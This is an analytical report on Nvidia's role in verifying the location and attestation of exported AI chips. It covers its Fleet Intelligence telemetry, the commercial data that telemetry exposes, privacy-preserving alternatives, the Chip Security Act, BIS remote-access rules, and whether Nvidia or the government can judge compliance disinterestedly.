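| Workload | The time of each check | Utilisation, memory use, power, traffic between GPUs and the type of arithmetic | How busy the chips are, and roughly what kind of work they do |

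Nvidia gives a believable maintenance reason for every field. An engineer diagnosing a slow GPU, for example, may well need to know which processor sits next to it. But Nvidia also sells processors and network cards. The first half of a network card's hardware address normally identifies its manufacturer, so a field that helps an operator map its network could also show Nvidia which operators buy network cards from other companies.

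The workload data are detailed enough to distinguish the integer arithmetic typical of compressed models already serving users from the half-precision arithmetic common in training, and both from the double-precision arithmetic of scientific simulation. Nvidia says the energy counter helps with "understanding which workloads or tenants consume the most power over time". It intends this as a service to the operator, but the readings are stored on Nvidia's servers.

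Nvidia still sees only a small part of the world's accelerators this way. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs in late 2026, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NDTV Profit's *What Are AI Neoclouds* reports that one neocloud, Firmus, plans to put 170,000 on a single campus in Indonesia. The new requirement for non-US neoclouds should quickly raise the number of GPUs covered. These companies can't easily decline, because official partner status brings preferred access to Nvidia's chips and, in Southeast Asia, now depends on enrolment, according to Tom's Hardware.

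### What Nvidia has promised

Under its privacy notice for attestation, Nvidia collects the data to provide the service and for "security, debugging, and troubleshooting purposes". It deletes the data when it no longer needs them for those purposes, but it sets no fixed retention period. Those purposes don't include pricing or sales, so a sales team that used attestation records to prepare for a negotiation would be going beyond what Nvidia told its customers. "Security" clearly covers the search for a stolen key, and the word is loose enough that Nvidia might argue it covers the search for a smuggled chip too.

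Fleet Intelligence keeps its data for 365 days by default, and the customer can change that period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. The guide doesn't mention backups, or totals that Nvidia might calculate before deleting the data.

If Nvidia's general terms for cloud services govern Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia may use performance and usage data to "operate and improve" the service. A confidentiality clause would also restrict each side to using the other's confidential information only to exercise its rights and carry out its obligations under the agreement. The clause covers information that a reasonable business would recognise as confidential, which probably includes utilisation figures. It expires after five years, when those figures are of little commercial interest.

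Nvidia's general terms forbid customers to use the service to develop competing products, and its terms for developers who test its attestation services contain a similar ban on using the results. But the general terms don't include an equally specific promise to keep customers' usage data away from Nvidia's own sales or product teams. An operator would have to rely on the confidentiality clause, and would first have to find out that somebody had broken it.

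### What 28,000 missing chips reveal

Suppose an operator has bought 80,000 GPUs and 52,000 of them have attested in the past 30 days. The count alone doesn't show whether the other 28,000, or 35%, are uninstalled, idle, offline or resold.

Nvidia can narrow this down with records it already has. Suppose 15,000 of the missing chips shipped within the last six weeks and are probably still in boxes, and 3,000 have gone back for repair. That leaves 10,000. If 6,000 have never attested, the operator may be waiting for a building or a power connection. If the other 4,000 had always reported from one address and all stopped on the same weekend, a site has probably closed, lost its connection or changed hands. If those chips reappear a month later under another company's account, Nvidia knows that the operator sold or leased them.

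Suppose the operator wants 20,000 more chips at $30,000 each and asks for a 5% discount, worth $30m. Normally it can bluff about how badly it needs them. If Nvidia can see that nearly all of the operator's chips are running at full capacity, it knows the operator can't wait and can refuse the discount. If it sees 10,000 unused chips, it might send the next batch to another customer. Nvidia could defend that second decision, since scarce chips help nobody if they sit unused. But the operator gave up the information for a compliance check, and Nvidia would be using it against the operator in a negotiation.

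New chip identities can reveal a new data centre. If 3,000 chips that have never reported before start reporting from an unfamiliar network address in Johor, Nvidia learns about the site, perhaps before the operator has announced it. An operator can make the site harder to identify by sending the traffic from all its sites through one gateway, but the address would then be useless for checking location.

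Falling use is harder to interpret. If average utilisation drops from 80% to 55% over three months while the number of chips stays the same, the operator may have moved work to a rival's accelerators, lost a customer or found more efficient software. Nvidia's salespeople could probably work out which by asking a few ordinary questions, because they would already know that use had fallen.

### Who could lose from this

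The cloud companies that design their own AI chips have the most obvious reason to worry. Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy from Nvidia while trying to depend on it less, and utilisation figures would show how fast they were succeeding. The Fleet Intelligence requirement doesn't apply to them because they are American hyperscalers, but they also rent capacity from neoclouds. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A 'Good Day' For Neoclouds* mentions a Nebius site in New Jersey and an IREN data centre that serve Microsoft. Telemetry from a site with one known tenant reveals that tenant's usage, so if Nebius ran the agent in New Jersey, Nvidia could see how heavily Microsoft used the chips it rented there.

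The chipmaker could learn secrets about AI developers' training runs. In a large run, thousands of GPUs work at almost the same intensity for weeks, exchange data at regular intervals and stop together when something fails. Anyone who can see this pattern can estimate the run's size by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed it reaches. For example, 16,000 chips running for 70 days (about 6 million seconds) at 40% of a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 8.7 × 10²⁵ operations. A competitor would like to know that figure months before the model came out. Nvidia releases models of its own and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Telemetry doesn't reveal the secrets that developers guard most closely, such as the training data, the model's design or what users ask it.

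A chipmaker whose service verified several makers' devices could learn about its rivals' business. Intel is already in this position on a small scale, since it sells AI accelerators and its attestation service supports Nvidia's H100 and B200. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and Nvidia, explain that the customer's software can send GPU evidence to Nvidia's own service, NRAS, either directly or through Intel's service. When the evidence goes through Intel, Intel could count how many Nvidia chips its customers use. If Nvidia ever ran a verifier for the whole industry, it could likewise count AMD's chips, and could also see how often AMD's firmware failed verification.

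### How much of this does Nvidia already know?

A supplier of expensive equipment knows a lot about its customers without any telemetry. Nvidia has its customers' orders, delivery dates, support tickets, repair records and plans. Colette Kress, the finance chief, told investors in August 2026 that customer forecasts implied growth could double the following year, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia's Blowout Q2*. She also described Nvidia's computing capacity as "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". She wouldn't have needed telemetry to make that claim, because a cloud company with no spare capacity will say so when it asks for more chips.

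Nvidia knows most about the neoclouds it helps to finance. Its agreements with some of them can give it a share of their revenue, so it must be able to see how much they earn. Asianet Newsable reports that Nvidia can also buy up to $6.3bn of capacity that CoreWeave hasn't sold to others, which it could hardly do without knowing what is unsold. For these companies, verification traffic mostly lets Nvidia check figures it already receives.

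Nvidia could learn much more from verification traffic when it sells through server makers. It often doesn't know who ends up with those chips, as the gap in its Megaspeed inventory suggests, and could find out through attestation. Telemetry is also more timely and detailed than customer forecasts. Forecasts arrive every few months and contain whatever the customer chooses to include, while telemetry arrives continuously and is harder to distort for a negotiation. The extra commercial value to Nvidia is therefore probably modest for data from its biggest direct customers and considerable for data from mid-sized operators, who are also least able to refuse to provide it.

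### Three companies that could see too much

US competition officials have worried about Nvidia in a similar position before. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to pay $40bn for Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to most of the chip industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the purchase in December 2021. Its complaint was mostly about Nvidia's power to restrict rivals' access to Arm's designs, but it also objected to what Nvidia would learn from Arm's customers. These companies, which include Nvidia's competitors, routinely tell Arm about products in development to get technical help. The FTC argued that they did so because Arm was neutral, and that they would stop trusting Arm if Nvidia owned it.

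Nvidia said it would keep Arm's licensing open to everyone. It abandoned the deal in February 2022, before the trial, so no judge decided whether the FTC was right. The complaint is a prediction about Nvidia's incentives, not evidence of misconduct, but it shows that a regulator can treat access to rivals' information as a harm before anyone has abused it. An unreleased chip design is more sensitive than a utilisation graph, but Arm's licensees had more choice about what to share than an operator that must run Fleet Intelligence has.

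Amazon's case went further, because investigators examined how the company actually used data. Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells its own goods there. In November 2020 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's retail business was using non-public data about those sellers, such as their orders, revenues and shipments, to decide what to sell and at what price. Amazon disagreed, but in December 2022 it made legally binding commitments not to use such data in its competing retail business. The commitments cover automated systems as well as employees, and a trustee monitors compliance. The Commission closed the case without finding that Amazon had broken the law.

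Amazon had an internal policy against using individual sellers' data to develop its own brands. In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had looked at such data anyway, or had got around the rule by using "aggregated" data. One aggregate report, on car-boot organisers, covered two sellers, one of which made more than 99% of the sales. Amazon said that such use would break its rules, and it opened an investigation. Nvidia's stated purposes for attestation data are a similar policy, and outsiders currently cannot check whether its staff follow them.

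Facebook's misuse is the best documented. In 2013 it bought Onavo, whose free app promised to protect users' data by routing their phone traffic through its servers. The routing let Facebook see which other apps people used. Internal documents that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018 show Facebook using Onavo data to compare the popularity of rival apps, including WhatsApp, which it agreed to buy in 2014 for $19bn. Apple forced Onavo's app out of its store in 2018 and Facebook closed it the next year. In 2023 an Australian court ordered two subsidiaries of Facebook's parent company to pay A$20m in total for misleading users about what happened to their data.

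The fine was less than a thousandth of what Facebook paid for WhatsApp, and it was for failing to tell users, not for using the data against competitors. Onavo resembles a compliance tool in that people installed it for protection, and the company running it had a second use for the data that passed through. These cases show that the temptation to misuse such data is real and that a company's own rules don't always stop its staff. They can't show how often companies resist the temptation, because they became public when something went wrong or looked likely to.

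### The web's retreat from live certificate checks

Websites prove their identity with certificates. For years, browsers could use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the issuer whether a certificate was still valid, but each request reveals to the issuer which site a person at a particular IP address is visiting. Nvidia's revocation service uses the same protocol.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to hundreds of millions of websites, announced in July 2024 that it would stop answering these questions, and it switched the service off in August 2025. Its main reason was privacy. It didn't deliberately keep records of who had asked about which site, but it said a government could legally compel it to start. Cost was another reason, since the service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Google's Chrome browser had dropped routine live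 checks in 2012, largely because they were slow and an attacker could often block them.

Browsers now mostly download lists of revoked certificates and check certificates against them locally. Nvidia could publish a similar list for GPUs. A list of 100,000 revoked chips, at 20 bytes each, would be 2 megabytes, small enough for a data centre to download every hour. Nvidia would then learn that somebody had fetched the list, but not which chips they were checking.

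Apple, also a hardware maker, had a similar problem. In November 2020 one of its servers slowed down and many Mac owners couldn't open their apps, because Macs were contacting Apple to check the app developers' certificates. Those requests were unencrypted. Apple said it had never combined data from the checks with information about users, but it also stopped logging IP addresses, deleted the ones it had and promised to encrypt the checks. Requests to Nvidia's revocation service are encrypted, so people on the network between the operator and Nvidia can't read them, but Nvidia still can.

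### Ways to send Nvidia less

An operator can run the comparison on its own machines, which keeps the chip's full evidence away from NRAS. But a local verifier normally still contacts Nvidia for reference values and certificate status, and fails if it can't reach them, so Nvidia learns which chips the operator is checking. The operator can also keep its telemetry from Nvidia, because Nvidia's agent can write the data to local files or send it to another company's monitoring system. Engineers can still track chip temperatures this way, but a regulator would have to trust the operator to report the data accurately.

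Caching reduces the traffic further. Trust Outpost, the on-site system that stores Nvidia's manifests and certificate statuses, lets an operator check a chip repeatedly without telling Nvidia each time. Using it requires an agreement with Nvidia. If the cache requests the status of each chip once a day, Nvidia learns which chips the operator cares about but not when a job starts. The operator could also attach a recent signed status to the evidence, so the verifier doesn't have to contact Nvidia at all. Both methods make verifiers slower to notice a revocation.

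Nvidia's confidential-computing terms limit how much a cloud company can hide from Nvidia by caching verification results. The company must publish how often it refreshes the cache, and it can't stop its customers from going to Nvidia directly. This protects customers, who may not trust the cached results, but it also means Nvidia may learn about the cloud company's chips from their requests.

A relay hides the sender instead. With Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard from 2024, an independent relay sees where a request comes from but can't read it, and the recipient can read it but can't see its origin. This works only if the two don't share what they know. Intel's service already acts as a crude relay when it forwards GPU evidence, because Nvidia presumably sees Intel's address and not the customer's. But Intel can read what it forwards, and a customer that supplies its own Nvidia access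 key identifies itself to Nvidia. No relay can hide the chip's certificate, which Nvidia can look up in its sales records.

#### Signing as a member of a group

Hiding the chip's identity takes different cryptography. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) gives each chip its own secret key, but one public key verifies the signatures of a whole group of chips. A verifier learns that a genuine chip signed the report but not which one, and even Intel can't identify the chip from the signature.

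Revoking a compromised chip is more awkward than revoking an ordinary certificate. If investigators know that a signature came from a compromised chip but don't have the chip's key, every other chip has to prove that it didn't make that signature. With 1,000 such signatures on the revocation list, each report needs 1,000 proofs. Anonymity also makes cheating easier, because an operator that has sold 20 chips could use one remaining chip to answer for all 21. EPID can prevent this with a setting that lets a verifier tell when two signatures it receives come from the same chip. Nvidia could then count 52,000 different chips without learning which ones they were.

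Intel used EPID in SGX, so it couldn't tell which machine had signed. But verifiers had to send the signatures to a service that Intel ran, which let Intel see which company was checking and how often. Intel closed that service in April 2025. Under its replacement, companies can verify signatures themselves, using ordinary certificates that identify each machine. An operator worried about its chipmaker may prefer this arrangement, because Intel learns less about who is checking, although the verifier learns more than before.

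#### Reporting only totals

An independent party could also collect the individual reports and pass on only totals, such as the number of chips running at each site every month. Monthly totals would hide most of the detail in a training run, but they would still reveal a lot about small groups, as Amazon's two-seller report did. If a site has one tenant, its total is that tenant's total. If the count falls from 52,000 to 48,000 just after a company shuts a data centre, anyone can work out that the data centre held about 4,000 chips.

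### What the regulator can't do without

BIS may need exactly the details that these techniques remove. How much it needs depends on what it wants to find out.

| Question | What the answer requires | What could prevent an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this chip run approved firmware? | A valid signature from a genuine chip | None of these techniques |
| How many of the 80,000 chips are running? | A count in which no chip appears twice | Group signatures without the counting feature |
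| Is this chip still in Malaysia? | A network address, or a timed reply direct from the chip | A relay, which hides the address and adds delay |
| Who last ran a chip that police found in Shenzhen? | The chip's identity, linked to an operator over time | Group signatures, totals or early deletion |

Privacy protections barely interfere with answering the first question, but export control depends mostly on the last two. In the earlier example, BIS would learn from an anonymous count that 28,000 chips were missing, but not which ones, so it couldn't recognise one of them in a smuggler's warehouse. Short retention causes a similar problem. Megaspeed began its large purchases in 2024 and the Commerce Department moved against it in November 2026, so records deleted after 365 days would have been gone before the case was ready.

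Nvidia also has a good security reason to want identifiers. If a criminal copies a chip's secret key, reports under the same identity may start coming from two countries, and only someone who sees both the identity and the addresses will notice. Pooled telemetry also helps find hardware faults. One operator with 500 GPUs can't tell that a particular batch tends to fail after 14 months, but Nvidia could see the pattern across many customers and warn them all.

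BIS could keep some of this information from Nvidia by running the relay itself. BIS would know which operator and site had sent each request, while Nvidia would see only the chip's certificate and measurements. Nvidia could still compare the certificates with its sales records and count the missing chips, but it would find it harder to identify new sites or link a burst of activity to a tenant. BIS would have to keep the relay running, because an outage would interrupt checks around the world. Foreign operators would also have to tell the US government where their data centres are, and some might prefer to tell Nvidia.

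## Why do governments rely on the chipmaker, and how do their rules treat the conflict?

BIS leaves remote checks of accelerators to Nvidia, for good reasons unrelated to lobbying.

### The case for the chipmaker as judge

Nvidia knows its chips better than any verifier that might replace it. If 3,000 accelerators in four countries failed their checks on the same morning, Nvidia's engineers could probably work out within hours whether a faulty update was to blame, because they wrote the update. A BIS official would have to ask Nvidia. A government verifier would therefore still depend on the chipmaker's explanation in many of the hardest cases.

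BIS is also very small for the job. In the early 2020s it carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products. In each check, an official confirms that exported goods are where they should be. In 2025 BIS had a budget of about $191m and one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia combined. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (September 2025) attributes BIS's failure to stop smuggling to this lack of resources. By contrast, a service that collects one report a day from each of 100,000 GPUs receives 36.5 million reports a year, though each report shows less than an end-use check would.

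A supplier can also act where a government can't. American officials need the host country's agreement to inspect a warehouse in Malaysia, while a supplier can make access a condition of sale. It can also stop selling on suspicion alone. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list 17 months before the Commerce Department moved to restrict exports to the company, although Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia's chips in the meantime.

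Nvidia also has more to lose from a scandal than most officials, who are rarely questioned by Congress when they miss a diversion. In December 2026, the company's chief executive faced closed-door interviews with three congressional committees and a public hearing, according to *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026).

These are strong reasons to involve Nvidia. It has to supply the keys and reference values, and it is the natural party to follow up with an operator whose chips stop responding. But these reasons don't show that Nvidia should also decide whether the operator's explanation is good enough. The staffing argument comes closest, since somebody has to read the results, but staffing is partly a question of money. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, estimated that timing-based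 location checks would need 100 to 500 new servers near major data centres, at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5m and $12.5m a year, or at most about 7% of BIS's 2025 budget. Analysts to investigate odd replies would add to the cost, but a government could afford them.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the main attempt to make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster backed a matching bill in the House. The original Senate text gave the Commerce secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips. It also required licence holders to promptly report credible information that a chip had been moved, diverted or tampered with.

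The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate's defence bill included it, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November, but the House had passed its own defence bill without comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman who could have blocked the act approved it. Negotiators had made only minimal changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act will therefore probably become law, but as of 4 December Congress still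 had to pass the final defence bill.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered to the House defence bill in June, has the most detailed recent wording. It would give the secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad, so that someone can reliably verify whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The amendment doesn't direct the secretary to apply this to companies that only manufacture chips, so much of the burden would fall on designers such as Nvidia.

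A mechanism can be almost anything, including software, hardware or a visit. The conflict of interest differs among the several examples in the amendment.

| Accepted mechanism | Who would supply the answer | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Regular on-site audits or inventories | Whoever makes the visit | Strong if the seller does, weak if BIS does |
| Regular statements that all the chips are accounted for | A company with headquarters in the US, its subsidiary, or another entity that the secretary considers reliable | Strong if the company owns the chips, because it vouches for itself |
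| Timed replies to a trusted landmark server | Whoever runs the server and reads the delays | Strong if the seller does |

The amendment calls the statements in the second row "attestations", but a company makes them, rather than a chip signing them. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could satisfy the law by certifying that it kept continuous and secure control of the chips. This may be reasonable, since such companies are unlikely to smuggle chips, but the company is still certifying its own compliance.

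Huizenga would also let the secretary require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. That is a much better trigger than a confirmed violation, because a seller would have to report the lack of an answer and couldn't put off reporting an unresponsive chip while it waited for one more document. But the secretary could leave this requirement out of the final rule, whereas the original bill made reporting compulsory once a licence holder had credible information. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a reasonable time.

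The amendment would also let the commerce secretary verify the location and ownership of exported chips, keep a record of where each one is and who uses it, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide this information. With such a record, BIS might have noticed the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's Megaspeed inventory. These powers are optional too, and BIS would need more staff to use them.

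The amendment's provisions on verification, reporting and enforcement treat a verifier that sells the chips the same as one that doesn't. But they protect a commercial interest by letting the secretary waive the requirements after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests and that existing export powers haven't dealt with foreign competition. The secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Nvidia would have an obvious reason to ask for a waiver, and it would hold much of the sales data the secretary needed to justify one.

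### The remote-access rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS released another measure, a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting accelerators abroad that they can't buy. It took effect three days later as an interim final rule, which means it applies while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100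 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

To show that it didn't know of such a use, the seller must obtain and keep records of how the data centre screens its customers. If the data centre can't or won't say who those customers are, the seller must resolve that warning sign before shipping anything. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the seller must also tell buyers that a later change of use could require a licence.

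Remote attestation hardly helps here, because a chip's signed report doesn't show who is renting it. Nvidia has to read a data centre's paperwork and decide whether to believe it. The data centre screens its customers, Nvidia screens the data centre, and each makes money if it approves. The duties these two legal summaries describe don't require the people who screen to be separate from the people who sell. They rely on the threat of punishing a seller that knew of a violation or ignored signs of one.

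BIS has also made past sales legally riskier. Many companies believed that renting computing power to Chinese customers was legal. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now maintains that an October 2023 rule had already prohibited exports for that purpose. If BIS is right, a chipmaker that asks a past customer to identify the users of its chips may find evidence that its own sales broke the rule. In the payoff model, this raises L, the liability a finding creates, for many of the customers whose records most need examining.

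### Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's closed-door interviews began. According to the announcement, the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits".

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers about 100,000 GPUs, which is a small start. Data-centre customers spent $107.6bn in the October quarter. If they paid $50,000 for each GPU and the equipment around it, they bought more than two million GPUs, and the tool would cover less than 5% of that one quarter's sales.

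It isn't entirely clear which companies Nvidia's requirement covers. Nvidia named none, though Moran suggests it could cover IREN and Nebius, whose shares both rose by about 9% after the announcement. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the requirement as applying to some data centres outside the US, while Nvidia's wording refers to non-US providers. If the requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, an American neocloud could run a site in Malaysia without the tool. Nebius's site in New Jersey is exempt if the location of the data centre matters instead. Part of BIS's own rule is based on headquarters, as MeriTalk explains. It requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries but exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

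The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), so an operator can't pressure Nvidia by threatening to withhold a fee. But Nvidia pays for the checks out of its chip sales revenue and decides how much to spend. If it assigned three people to investigate unresponsive chips when thirty were needed, operators wouldn't complain.

In its paragraph on Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia doesn't say who would judge the data in a BIS audit. BIS could compare the GPUs' signed reports with the reference values itself, accept Nvidia's pass-or-fail result, or ask Nvidia to explain each failure and then decide whether the explanation was good enough. Nvidia's influence over the verdict would be quite different in each case. Nvidia also doesn't say whether it has to tell BIS about a failure between audits. If it doesn't have to, a chip could stop reporting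 in January and BIS might not find out until an audit in June.

Resellers may want Fleet Intelligence for commercial reasons. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules were another hurdle for honest customers who had already passed screening. But he said his company would adopt the tool if that helped get those customers approved.

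Nvidia could become more honest if BIS starts approving licences partly because a buyer runs Fleet Intelligence. Until now, few of its customers have needed anyone to believe its compliance verdicts, but many then would. One exposed cover-up could delay licences for every customer that relies on the tool, which would raise F, the cost of getting caught. However, Nvidia would also gain from a high pass rate, since a long list of failures would make BIS less willing to approve the next sale.

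### The argument over tracking

Industry groups have mostly argued that compulsory tracking might not work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and another trade group, TechNet, asked a House committee to reconsider the "burdensome" requirements and study their feasibility first, Transformer reports. In March 2026 the SIA, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae's account of an MIT Technology Review article.

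Foster told that magazine that Nvidia's representatives had been much more positive in private. When he discussed the technical side with them, they said of course they could do it. He said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. Nvidia's November requirement makes the account easier to believe, although giving existing software to some customers is simpler than covering every exported chip to a regulator's satisfaction.

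Nvidia has also argued that there is little diversion to find. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any, and in early October 2026 the company called the amount that authorities and journalists had uncovered insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. Nvidia may sincerely believe this, but someone who expects to find almost no smuggling will accept a broken router as an explanation more readily than someone who expects a lot.

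Nvidia has also helped shape the law. Eastland reports that in 2025 it led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Nvidia now supports priority for American and allied customers, as Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, pointed out to Huang at the December hearing.

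Researchers who favour location checks have focused on feasibility and cost. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told Transformer that Nvidia's chips already contain the key a location check needs. IAPS researchers suggested that the firmware update might cost less than $1m. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found in September 2026 that timed replies were the cheapest of the options in the bill, according to Infobae. These findings weaken the claim that tracking is impractical, but leave open who should read the results.

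In Transformer's survey of the debate, Nvidia's commercial interests help explain why it resists the bill, but none of the researchers quoted discusses whether Nvidia would judge its customers fairly. Erich Grunewald of IAPS describes a system built on "trusted" landmark servers. Trust matters because whoever runs the servers could ignore a slow reply from a favoured customer. The omission is understandable, since there was little point in debating Nvidia's fairness while the industry denied that the check could work. The question is harder to put off now that Nvidia requires some customers to run such a check.

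Some critics object to the mechanism itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares it with the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in Clipper in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. Clipper's history is a fair warning that a new security mechanism can introduce new weaknesses. But a timing check, unlike Clipper, doesn't need access to the data a chip processes.

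BIS might fear that Nvidia will protect its customers, but China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, fears that it will serve the US government. In July 2025 the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors. Even compliant foreign buyers may share some of the regulator's fear, so a reputation for strictness could lose Nvidia sales well beyond the operators it judges noncompliant. The payoff model leaves out these lost sales because it considers one customer at a time.

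Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips need a licence to operate and must verify it before they connect. The present bill would only show where chips are, and the June amendment says that nothing in it directs the secretary to require a kill switch. Under Foster's plan, the party that judged compliance might be able to stop a data centre from working, so a biased judgment could do far more damage.

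### Would a government verifier be disinterested?

BIS is the obvious alternative to the chipmaker as a judge of compliance because it doesn't sell chips, but it belongs to a government that collects money from some chip sales and wants American companies to sell more chips.

In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. That December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. In January 2026 a BIS rule let officials consider such exports case by case, replacing a presumption of refusal. The government put a 25% tariff on the chips, which it could collect when they passed through the US on their way from Taiwan to China.

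The January rule requires a third-party laboratory to confirm a chip's technical capabilities before it can go to China, according to Reuters' report at the time. The testing also gave the chips a reason to pass through the US, where they became subject to the tariff. Nvidia has to certify that American customers have enough supply, and China can't receive more than half the volume sold to those customers. Chinese buyers have to show adequate security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes.

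So BIS can require someone other than the seller to measure a chip. The test has some use, because a chipmaker could gain by understating a chip's power to keep it under the export limit. But performance is among the easier things to check, and an outside laboratory would probably get the same figure as Nvidia. The requirement that the laboratory be independent, however strictly BIS defines it, covers only the testing of the chip. It is much harder to judge whether a buyer will pass the chips on to the army, and that judgement starts from what the buyer and seller tell BIS.

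By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland, but it had earned $2.4bn from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. If the government took 25% of that, it would collect $600m, over three times BIS's budget for 2025. The sum is tiny compared with total federal revenue, and BIS doesn't keep it. The levy also gives the government a reason to catch smugglers, who don't pay it. The conflict is sharper when the suspect is a licensed buyer, because an official who found that the buyer had passed on its chips might end payments that the president had negotiated.

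The wish to promote exports is probably a stronger influence than the levy. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to set up a programme to promote American AI technology abroad, including chips. In its AI Action Plan that month, the White House also told officials to explore location verification, so the administration wanted both wider sales and better checks. A strict verdict on a large foreign operator would help with the checks but hurt sales.

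BIS also answers to politicians with opinions about Nvidia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly before it reinstated Huang. An official who reported to that president might hesitate to fail one of Nvidia's biggest customers on compliance. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. Cantwell is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, but the department's own dates show that more than a year passed between the on-site check and the restrictions.

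Political pressure could also make BIS too severe. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate Nvidia and the chip trade. A bureau under pressure to produce cases might treat a network fault in Johor as a violation. The operator there would be less likely to get a hearing in Washington than an American company.

Still, a government's conflict of interest differs from a seller's in important ways. BIS doesn't lose $4.5bn of profit when it finds one cloud company noncompliant, and its staff don't earn bonuses on chip sales. Congress can demand its records, and its department's inspector general can examine how it reached a decision. Its mistakes would also often differ from Nvidia's, so a disagreement between the two could reveal a problem that either might have missed alone. A second opinion from BIS would be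 least useful on a very large sale to a friendly country, because BIS and Nvidia would both want the sale to go ahead.

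## Which safeguards weaken the conflict?

The chipmaker and the government both have a stake in the result of a check, but good rules can leave them less room to act on their interests. The chipmaker's conflict works through four channels: motive (what it gains or loses by a verdict), judgement (its freedom to decide unclear cases), information (what it learns about customers from the checks), and self-review (its stake in finding its own chips and firmware sound). Most safeguards affect only one or two of these.

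### Who the compliance staff answer to

Reporting lines affect how much motive an employee has to avoid an adverse finding. If the person who decides how to treat an unresponsive chip reports to a sales executive, an adverse finding hurts her boss's results. Letting her take the case directly to the directors ensures that someone with less to lose will at least hear it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) guides prosecutors in deciding how to treat a company under investigation. It tells them to ask whether compliance staff report directly to anyone on the board, how often they meet the directors, and whether senior managers sit in. It also tells them to ask whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a deal, and evidence of that is harder to fake than an organisation chart.

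Nvidia changed its reporting lines three times in November 2026. On 17 November, it announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three directors. The export-compliance team would report to this committee, and to the chief executive on daily operations. On 23 November, when the board reinstated Huang, Nvidia (2026) said a new chief compliance officer would report to the board's nominations and governance committee. A week later, Nvidia said the officer would report to the chief executive and the board. It didn't explain how that would work, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*.

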